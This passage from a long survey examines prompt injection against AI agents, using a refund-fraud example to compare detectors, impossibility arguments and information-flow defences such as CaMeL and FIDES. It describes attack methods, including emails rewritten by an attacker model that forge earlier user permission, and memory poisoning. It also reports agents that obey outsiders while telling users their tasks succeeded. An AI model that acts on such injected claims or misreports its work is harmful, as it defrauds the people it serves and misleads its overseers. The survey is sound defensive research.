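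| Detector | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention Tracker | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| PIShield | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

PIShield did best on the attacks that mattered least, because a blatant injection is easy both for a probe to recognise and for the model to refuse. The role probe and Attention Tracker come closer to measuring whether the text is steering the model, so they did better on successful attacks. Recognition alone may not protect an agent. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues that examined 634 turns in which a probe had flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

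A score of 82% is too low for a detector that works alone. If each detector's scores for clean and attacked inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the role probe would catch only about 15% of successful attacks on Qwen3.6 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Attention Tracker would catch about half. Even these figures may be too high, because Gupta and Tembey review other work in which probes had learned shortcuts, such as text length or the source dataset.

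Legitimate text could also set off a role probe. The user messages in Ye and colleagues' test contained no injection, yet they had user scores of 76% to 88% when placed inside tool tags. Many genuine emails to an assistant are requests in the same style. A detector that flagged every tool result written like a user message would flag much of the refund assistant's normal mail.

Nobody in these studies attacked the role probe itself. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks by checking whether the model obeyed them, but the attacker never received a detector's score. An attacker with a copy of an open model could train the same probe and rewrite the injected text until it scored low. If the measured role causes obedience, the rewritten text should succeed less often, much as an illusory attacker loses influence by staying stealthy. The 2% success rate in the lowest-scoring group suggests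 the drop would be large, though an attacker who can make many attempts may accept it.

An attacker may also give up less to evade the probe than that group suggests, because nobody had optimised its framings against the probe. A linear probe reads only a few of the thousands of directions in a hidden state. An attacker with the model's weights might be able to search for text that barely changes the hidden state along those directions but still diverts the agent. A defender could retrain the probe on such text, but the attacker could then search again.

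A probe can't get around the limit on detectors either, because the model computes its hidden states from the text in its context. Those states can make evidence about the source easier to use, but they contain none that wasn't already in the text. The refund message doesn't depend on role confusion, because the assistant can correctly represent it as a stranger's email and still believe the claim.

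## The case that some injections cannot be told from honest text

Even an agent that keeps perfect track of its sources can't tell from the refund message alone whether the approval is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (May 2026, revised in November) argue that false claims such as an invented approval will make up a growing share of attacks as agents take on more work. They think prompt injection is becoming a problem of judgement, which separating instructions from data can't solve.

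### Contextual integrity

They borrow a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, the acceptability of a flow of information depends on the norms of its setting. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the results are the same. The theory describes each flow by five parameters. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the flow is allowed, such as the patient's consent.

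| Parameter | Honest refund request | What may be false in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee who took the trip | An outsider writes in the employee's name |
| Recipient | The assistant, which may pay refunds | The request belongs with another department |
| Subject | The employee and the trip | The trip never took place |
| Type of information | A request for a travel refund | The expense was private |
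| Transmission principle | The department head approved it | Nobody approved it |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe three ways to make an agent violate a norm. An attacker can misrepresent the flow, as the refund fraudster does. He can manipulate the norm itself, for example by arguing that the user will suffer if the assistant does nothing. Or he can mix several requests in one message, so that permission for one seems to cover the others. The theory explains why paying on an invented approval is wrong, but it gives the agent no way to tell that the approval was invented.

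### Two worlds with the same observation

The proof compares two states of the world. In w⁺ the department head approved the refund, and in w⁻ a fraudster made the approval up. The agent has a set of checks, V, and after running them it holds the observation

O(w) = (z, u),

where z is the verified evidence and u is everything it could not verify. The observation includes the agent's memory and all its tool results. Suppose that O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o. The agent's policy depends only on o, so it pays with the same probability p in both worlds. It therefore obeys the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p, and

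p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent with p = 0.3, for example, blocks 70% of honest requests and obeys 30% of attacks. This is the earlier limit on detectors when the total variation distance is zero. A larger model or better training can change p, but can't make it differ between the two worlds.

The argument depends on whether such a pair of worlds exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that one exists in every deployment, but if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, no choice of checks avoids the trade-off. They expect such pairs to become common, because attackers can invent endless stories while each check covers only some claims.

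Instead of checking every story, a defender can set a condition for each of the limited number of dangerous things an agent can do, such as requiring a matching entry in the approvals log for a refund. The agent still can't distinguish an approval given by phone and never logged from one that nobody gave. However, if 4% of honest approvals go unlogged and the attacker can't alter the log, the rule blocks 4% of honest refunds and every forged one, which is far better than p and 1 − p.

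The theorem is not specific to language models. A human clerk with the same email and the same records would be equally unable to tell whether the email was honest, and companies have long managed such risks without eliminating them.

### Acting on a claim that nobody can check

The two error probabilities always add up to 1, but the harm from the errors depends on how common attacks are. If G is the gain from an honest payment and L the loss from a forged one, the rule from the section on games is that the agent should always pay when the share of honest requests among those it can't tell apart is above L/(L + G), and never pay when it is below. Suppose that paying an honest refund at once is worth $20 to the company, mostly in staff time, and paying a forged one costs it $500. Paying is worthwhile if more than 500/520, or 96.2%, of the requests are honest. If 99 requests in 100 are honest,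 the company gains 99 × $20 − $500 = $1,480 by paying them all, but if only 95 are, it loses $600.

A company that faces one forgery in 10,000 requests can therefore pay them all, even though it cannot tell forged requests from honest ones. If a forgery could cost $50,000 for the same $20 benefit, paying would be worthwhile only if more than 99.96% of requests were honest. The calculation treats the share of honest requests as fixed, but fraudsters would send more requests to an agent that always pays, as in the game with honest and hostile senders.

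### Paired emails

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of business emails that match in topic, tone and length and both mention an assistant. The attack email includes a clause that falsely says the assistant already has permission to act, while the honest email has a neutral alternative, such as an invitation to reply. The user wants only a summary or a similar task done with the attack email, but has authorised replies to the honest one.

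Versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.59 on these emails. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest text. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. At 0.43, a detector rates the honest email as more suspicious slightly more often than it does the attack.

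This is a useful warning to anyone who relies on Prompt Guard against false claims, but weak evidence that detection is impossible. The emails deliberately exclude the explicit techniques that Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find. The two emails in each pair also differ, because only the attack claims prior permission. A classifier trained on such pairs might learn to recognise that claim and score close to 1. It would then do badly in a real inbox, where honest colleagues also write that somebody has approved something.

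The second result concerns a model trained with SecAlign to ignore injected instructions. It sent unauthorised replies in 88.2% of the cases with a false claim of authority, compared with 54.0% for its base model. So training that helps against commands can leave a model more willing to act on a claim. The test covered only one trained model and one kind of email, so the size of the effect may not generalise. The injections in this test could also be told from honest text, because the user's own request showed that no reply was wanted.

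### Emails rewritten against the agent

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply to only 0.67% of these emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used the same model as an attacker. For each of 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised any reply, the attacker wrote an email and a judging model reported how the assistant had interpreted it. The attacker could revise the email for up to 15 rounds, in three separate attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

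The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so much of the gain came from a better disguise rather than from repeated attempts. The attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user. In its written reasoning, the assistant had called the original email an injection but described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated".

That mistake is closer to the confusion about sources in the last section than to a true tie. The surrounding software had data showing that the whole text arrived by email and that the user typed none of it to the assistant. A tie arises only if the assistant should also accept permission that the user gave in an earlier email, because a real quotation from that email and an invented one can look alike. Even then, the assistant could search the user's sent mail for the original.

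Two choices in the design favoured the attacker. He had the assistant's system prompt, and that prompt told the assistant not to ask the user whether to send a reply, though many companies would let it ask.

The same emails also worked on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can therefore prepare such an email on one model and use it on another.

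In a variant, the attacker had to persuade the assistant without inventing any permission. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed the user's consent anyway, so the success rate for argument alone is lower.

### Requests from people the user knows

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested newer models on a similar weakness. They took 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and planted one of several hazards in each. In one version, someone other than the user asks for a change only the user may make. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a contact emails to say the assistant should set a different one. In another, a record contains an instruction unrelated to the task.

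| Model | Tasks completed, no hazard | With a contact's request | With an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.5% | 37.7% | 62.8% |

On average, the contact's request made a model fail 42.2% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and the injected instruction made it fail 9.7%. In about half of the runs where an agent read the contact's message, it did what the contact wanted and told the user that the task had succeeded.

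The gap depends partly on how Lia and Dipta built the hazards. Injected instructions made agents fail 3.6% of tasks when they came in an email but 24.3% when they came in a text message. These failures are again mistakes of judgement, because each agent had the information it needed to decline. The refund assistant has a harder problem, because the fraudster's message contradicts nothing the user said.

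### What the user has already said

An agent can judge requests better if it knows more about what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asks for something else. In one condition the colleague made this other request immediately, and in another the colleague made one to ten ordinary requests first. They also ran a separate test with 100 email threads. In each thread, a colleague asked the assistant to do one thing it was allowed to do and to send a message to an outside contact, which it was not allowed to do. The user had stated that limit explicitly in half of the runs. The table shows the share of cases in which the assistant did what it should not have done. A dash means that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report no figure.

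| Model | New kind of request, no history | Same, with history | Outside message, no stated limit | Same, with stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

When given the history, the models still carried out 93% to 94% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant. The earlier requests seem to have served as examples of what the user meant. But an attacker who can influence early exchanges could use them to widen what the agent treats as normal.

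The explicit limit worked better, and it doesn't require the agent to decide whether anyone's story is true. But busy people delegate in vague terms, and a limit that is too broad blocks useful work.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a general limit that would not depend on the user's foresight. Facts that an agent reads may supply the details of actions the user has already authorised, but may not authorise new ones. An email could supply the amount of an authorised refund, but couldn't authorise the assistant to share a file. This rule would have stopped the rewritten emails, because the user had authorised no reply at all. It would not stop the refund fraud if the user had told the assistant to pay approved refunds. Whether a refund is approved would then be one of the details the assistant may take from what it reads, and the fraudster's email supplies a false answer.

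### False data in trusted fields

Some false claims are hard for a model to recognise but easy for ordinary software. A tool usually returns a record with several fields. In an email record, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while a stranger writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that text in the body can make a model misread the record and treat the stranger's words as if the service had supplied them. The agent then continues the user's task using false data.

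In AgentDojo, 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108, compared with 34.9% of the ordinary injections.

The software that builds the record can help the model tell which field is which. Choi and colleagues added a random tag, which an attacker can't predict, to every field name in JSON, a common record format. In tests of six models, attack success rates fell from between 31% and 43% to at most 3%, and accuracy on ordinary records fell by at most about seven percentage points. Removing suspicious punctuation from strangers' text blocked attacks about as well, but accuracy dropped from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need the same characters. Random tags work only for structured records and protect only the fields that the service supplies.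 They don't help the agent judge whether the body of the email is true.

### False facts in retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and answer questions from what they retrieve, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can plant a false answer. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small language model to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that don't fit the question. On test data from the same source as its training data, the model caught 99.4% of attacks and flagged 2.6% of safe texts.

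Rai then tried the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public collection of attacks that state false facts in fluent prose. It caught two of them (0.7%), whereas the same model had flagged 14.3% before its training. Training had apparently focused the model on instructions and made it less likely to flag text on vaguer grounds. Rai regards false facts as outside the detector's purpose and recommends checking them separately. That is a fair reading, since a false passage about the number of episodes in a television series looks just like a true one.

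A planted false fact can often be told from honest text, because other documents in the collection may give the correct answer. *RAGuard* (2026) defends against such false facts by training the search component to resist planted passages and adding a second layer of defence when the model writes its answer. *RAGuard* makes no claim about injected instructions, so a company worried about both would need two defences.

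Models also don't always use the knowledge they have. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes tests in which models ranked products, job postings and rental listings after reading invented claims. The models could tell that an invented concept was fake when asked directly, but when the claim appeared alone, they identified it as manipulation in only 1.2% of their written explanations. A more sceptical model could have avoided some of these mistakes without any new information.

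### False facts in memory

Memory can create a tie where none existed, because a memory system may rewrite a stranger's claim as a plain fact.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract short facts from conversations. Both turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator into a flat statement in every test, while a store that kept the original wording never did. An agent that read the flat statement then granted every request that an administrator could make. Attributing the statement to an unspecified user made a clear difference to only one of five models. Wording it as a rumor ("rumor has it" that Alice was an administrator) mattered far more, and four of the five models then granted none of the requests they should have refused.

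Kwon also tested warnings. With mem0, labeling the fact as unverified reduced wrongful approvals from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%. An instruction not to trust the memory reduced them to zero in a similar test, but the agents then referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. In the proof's terms, the warning only lowered p. When the agents could also consult a staff directory, all three models in that test decided every case correctly. The tests were small and artificial, and the directory was always right, so they show that a second source can help but not how much a real one would.

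Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long a single altered observation can influence an agent. They added one text to a tool result in the first of a series of tasks. The text contained an attacker's instruction adapted to the memory system in use. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column of the table comes from longer series of mixed tasks, in which the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

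| Memory system | Agent obeys in the first task | Memory supplies the text in later tasks | Agent obeys in at least one later task | Same, with a full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 93.4% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 92.8% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 72.2% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 71.7% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.6% | 30.1% | 12.9% |

With every system, the agent was more likely to obey the planted text at some later point than when it first read it. A test that stops after the first task therefore understates the risk. Earlier conversations competed with the planted text and weakened the attack, although only Letta stopped it completely.

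In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents that store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover attacks on memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant stored a fake booking provider from a web page and later recommended it. Forcepoint suggests scoring each memory for risk before the agent stores it, then rejecting or quarantining the risky ones, asking the user about them, or marking them as untrusted. Given Kwon's results, marking is probably the weakest option.

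### Checks that break the tie, and their price

A check can distinguish honest text from forged text if it gives different results in the two cases and the attacker can't control it. For a refund, there are three obvious candidates.

The department head could sign approvals digitally. A valid signature proves that someone with the department head's key approved exactly this text, so the text must include the amount, the recipient and the date, or a fraudster could reuse an old approval. The company has to issue keys to everyone who approves payments and replace them when people leave. Customers and other outsiders will rarely have such keys. A signature also doesn't show whether the signer was deceived, and anyone who takes over the department head's computer may be able to sign.

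Checking the approval through a second channel avoids most of the work that keys require. The assistant can look up the approval in a log, or contact the department head at an address from the company's directory. An address from the email would be useless, since the fraudster could answer. Lookups take little effort, but somebody must keep the log complete, because legitimate requests fail when their approvals are missing from it.

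Asking the user works even where no record exists, as long as the user knows the answer. It takes the user's attention, and the quality of the decision depends on the information on the screen. Choi and colleagues found that three coding agents asked for confirmation before accepting a change to a program, but their explanations relied on the attacker's false data, so the harmful change looked safe. The question must also reach a person. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text on a web page can lead browser agents to approve access that the user never mentioned in the task.

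The earlier figures of $20 and $500 show when a check is worth its cost. Suppose a lookup costs $1 per request, asking a person costs $6, and both always give the right answer. The table shows the company's gain per 100 requests.

| Honest requests | Pay all | Refuse all | Look up each | Ask about each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $1,948 | $0 | $1,898 | $1,398 |
| 99% | $1,480 | $0 | $1,880 | $1,380 |
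| 95% | −$600 | $0 | $1,800 | $1,300 |
| 50% | −$24,000 | $0 | $900 | $400 |

If nearly all requests are honest, checking costs more than it saves. When 99% are honest, a lookup is still worthwhile, but asking a person isn't. Even if the log is missing 4% of honest approvals, the lookup is worth about $1,800 per 100 requests. L rises with the size of the payment, but the price of a check stays about the same, so an assistant could pay small refunds at once and check the large ones.

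A company has no way to check some claims, such as a customer's report that a parcel arrived damaged. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) equates recognising an attack based on such a claim with detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so its software limits how much the worker can refund.

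## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

Supporters of limiting an agent's actions assume that some attack will always deceive the model, so they put the limits in ordinary software outside it. An attacker can fool the customer service worker in OpenAI's comparison, but he can't get a larger refund than the employer's software allows. Similarly, a stranger's email may mislead the model and change what it proposes, but the email can't change the code that releases the payment.

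The history of computer security gives some support to limiting what a deceived agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers ended SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. English has no grammar that makes this separation, so the same fix can't work inside a language model, but software can still check every tool call the model produces. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds such checks, so they have an interest in the argument.

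Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, adds that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That standard is too strict where each loss is small, since a filter can still greatly reduce a fraudster's income, but it is fair for an agent that could make one ruinous transfer.

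### Noninterference

The strictest limit is noninterference, which means that untrusted input cannot affect protected actions. Let u be everything the agent receives from trusted sources, o the untrusted text, and A(u, o) the sequence of protected actions, such as payments. Noninterference requires

A(u, o) = A(u, o′) for all u, o and o′.

If the agent makes random choices, noninterference requires each protected action to have the same probability with or without the attack. We saw earlier that an attack can change the probability of an action by at most the total variation distance between honest and attacked text. That bound doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed. Under noninterference, the probability of a protected action doesn't change even when the attack is obvious.

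A matching version of noninterference protects secrets by requiring that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Noninterference forbids those answers, although providing them is the assistant's whole purpose.

The refund assistant has the same difficulty with payments. If it pays when somebody asks by email, its payments depend on email. It would satisfy noninterference for payments if it instead paid every entry in the approvals log each evening and used the inbox only to write replies. Few jobs can be split this way, so most systems use information-flow control to enforce weaker rules. They track which data came from untrusted sources and restrict what those data can influence.

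### CaMeL: a plan made before the email is read

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It puts its results into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

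An injected command then can't choose a tool, but it can still change a value passed to one. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

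Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by attaching labels to values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, each label records where a value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user tells the refund assistant to pay today's requests if the approvals log contains them. A system built like CaMeL would work as follows:

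1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. The program extracts a trip number from each message, looks up the approval and pays.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the inbox and labels each message as a stranger's text.
3. The quarantined model reads a message and returns a trip number, which keeps the stranger's label.
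4. The interpreter looks up that trip in the log and takes the amount and the account from company records.
5. The payment policy checks where the approval, amount and account came from, and the interpreter pays only if all three came from company records.

The fraudster gets nothing, because the log has no entry for his refund. If his message contained a command, the worst it could do here is produce a wrong trip number. Strict tracking would cause a problem at step 4, because the stranger chose which entry to look up, so the entry would carry his label too. The policy therefore needs an exception that accepts amounts from the log no matter who selected the entry. With that exception, an attacker can still choose among refunds the company has already approved.

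Most of the protection in this example comes from the policy. If the policy accepted the quarantined model's report that the email mentions an approval, CaMeL would carry out its plan perfectly and pay the fraudster.

### FIDES: labels on everything the model has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model keep planning between steps. FIDES labels everything in the model's context. One part of each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both kinds is untrusted. The other part lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

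Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The second allows information to leave through a channel only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

FIDES hides the body of an email in a variable because, if the refund assistant read it directly, the assistant's context would become untrusted and FIDES would block payments from then on. The assistant can have a quarantined model answer a question about the email in a fixed form, such as a yes or no on whether it asks for a refund. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single yes or no, and a policy may allow such an answer to influence a payment. The assistant then uses company records to look up the approval and make the payment.

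The choice of question matters. A wrong answer about whether the message asks for a refund only leads to a needless lookup, but the company could lose the refund money if the assistant relied on a wrong answer about whether the department head approved it instead of checking the log.

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly into something an outsider sees. The outsider may still infer a little from which tools the agent calls. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively bar the agent from publicly visible actions after it had read anything confidential.

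### Results on AgentDojo

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines a fixed plan with labels. The planner writes a complete program once, and a checker follows the labels through every step and branch before any tool runs. If the checker rejects the program, the task fails. The planner can't revise the program, because repeated attempts might eventually produce one that evades the checker.

The table gives results on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. The systems used different models, so the rows are not a ranking. SPA's unprotected figure comes from the same planner with its label checks turned off.

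| System | Successful attacks with protection | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kinds it covers | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | None | 84% | 50% |
| SPA | 0.0% | 53% | 29% |

The CaMeL figures come from Narisetty and colleagues' summary, which also reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The FIDES percentages are simple averages over AgentDojo's four environments. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent, but that agent was under the same policies, which had cut its average completion rate to 42%. FIDES completed about 40% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, although 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent.

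Some tasks fail under FIDES because the model isn't capable enough. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Other tasks fail by design. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, and many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks payments after the agent has read such a file.

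The zeros are good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that a company would set the rules correctly. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so their labels covered every place the benchmark would attack, while a company would have to guess where attacks might come from. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the agent's text, for example by making a summary misleading. CaMeL's designers also exclude these.

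CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. Its designers demonstrated two such leaks, one through program errors that an attacker could trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of Python, whose error handling and loose data types make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. SPA avoids some of this difficulty by using a small language with only six kinds of step.

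Labels can also protect an agent's memory. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. SPA's planner receives only the fact that an invoice is in storage. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so the checker can still reject the payment. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

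### Taking tools away after the first untrusted text

For some agents, the software can withdraw the dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads something untrusted, instead of labeling every value. Dongol calls this a fence and proves what protection it gives against leaks.

He compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn no more about the user's data from it than from the reference agent. Suppose an injected command makes the calendar assistant send its owner's free times. This passes the test, because the attacker could have got them with an ordinary meeting request. Adding a password reset code to the message would fail the test, because the reference agent would never send the code.

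The theorem covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Every such plan is relatively secure if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives one back. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. His examples show why the tools must be withdrawn so early. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret while it still has its email tool, an injected command can send the secret out.

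The guarantee covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing. An agent that isn't allowed to take any action also satisfies it. For the refund assistant, blocking the payment tool after it reads a request would be too strict, because it has to read a request before it can pay one.

### Coarser rules for designers

A designer can also limit an agent without proofs, by deciding which abilities to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. If any of the three is completely absent, an attacker can't use the agent to steal data. External communication is hard to rule out, because web requests, images loaded from other sites and links the user clicks can all carry data out. The rule also doesn't address payments,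 which can do harm without revealing any data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers payments too. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. The refund assistant has all three. A company could restrict it to messages from known senders, but the fraudster may be a real employee, so a person would probably have to confirm payments. Meta warns that people may confirm without thinking, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer.

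*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some of an agent's flexibility for a firmer guarantee against such attacks.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Results cannot influence the agent | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
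| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text cannot add a tool call | The text can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A bad document affects only its own answer | Tasks that need several documents read together |
| Dual LLM: Willison's privileged and quarantined models | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | The quarantined model can return false values |
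| Code, then execute: the plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the program | The program's data can still be false |
| Context minimisation: the software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The message cannot steer the wording of the answer | The answer cannot use details from the message |

The guarantees depend on what the permitted actions can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Limits on a model's output may also leave room for an attack. One of their designs lets a quarantined model pass on names of up to 30 characters from untrusted software documentation. In his post about the paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) suspects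 that a creative attacker could fit something harmful into a name of that length.

### Bounds in bits and in dollars

Suppose a stranger's message can affect the rest of the system only by selecting one of k options that the developers have approved. For a given user request, the system then has at most k possible responses, however the attacker words the message. The selection passes at most log₂ k bits. If the refund assistant can pay the logged amount, ask for a receipt, refer the matter to a person or do nothing, k is 4 and each message passes at most 2 bits. A yes-or-no answer in FIDES passes at most 1 bit.

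Small amounts of information can add up, especially when they flow out of the agent. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, which is about 20 bits. If an attacker can make the agent's visible yes-or-no actions depend on the digits, 20 actions are enough to reveal the code, even if the agent never states it.

The number of bits also doesn't measure the size of the harm, since one bit can determine whether a company pays $20 or $2 million. A company can limit the money directly. If its payment software releases at most five automatic refunds a day, each of at most $200, it can lose no more than $1,000 a day to false refunds, or $7,000 if nobody notices for a week. This limit holds even if the attacker deceives the model every time, whereas with a detector, losses grow with the number of attempts.

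The limit has to apply to the whole company, because an attacker can easily use a new address for each claim. It also delays honest claims. If 20 honest claims arrive in a day, at least 15 have to wait for a person, and more have to wait if false claims take some of the five places. A company can combine the limit with a check of the approvals log, so that the limit matters only when the check fails.

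### Voting over passages

An assistant that answers questions from web pages usually has no official log to consult, but it may have several sources. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, has a model read each separately, and takes a vote. Seven passages support one answer and three support another.

An attacker who corrupts one of the seven can move its vote, which makes the result 6 to 4 and leaves the winner unchanged. If he corrupts two, he can force a 5 to 5 tie, and with three he wins 6 to 4. Each corrupted passage reduces the lead by at most two votes, so a lead of m votes is safe against c corrupted passages if

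m > 2c.

The defender sees only the final count, which may include votes from corrupted passages, but the same arithmetic applies. If the count is 7 to 3 and at most one passage is corrupt, the same answer would have won by at least 6 to 4 without the corruption.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) develops this idea into RobustRAG, a defence for models that answer from retrieved documents. It divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers so that a few bad ones have limited influence. Combining them is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently. Larger groups let a model combine facts from several passages, but they leave fewer votes. With five groups of two passages, a 4 to 1 vote survives one corrupted passage, but two in different groups can reverse it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar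 way of combining answers in their map-reduce design.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls a limited number of passages. Someone who publishes the same false claim on six websites could supply six of the ten, so the software should count independent sources, if it can identify them, instead of pages. The vote also can't correct an error that most honest sources share. Voting doesn't help the refund assistant, because it has only one email about the approval.

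### When the rules block true approvals

A rule that accepts only the approvals log blocks forged approvals, but it also blocks honest ones that nobody entered in the log.

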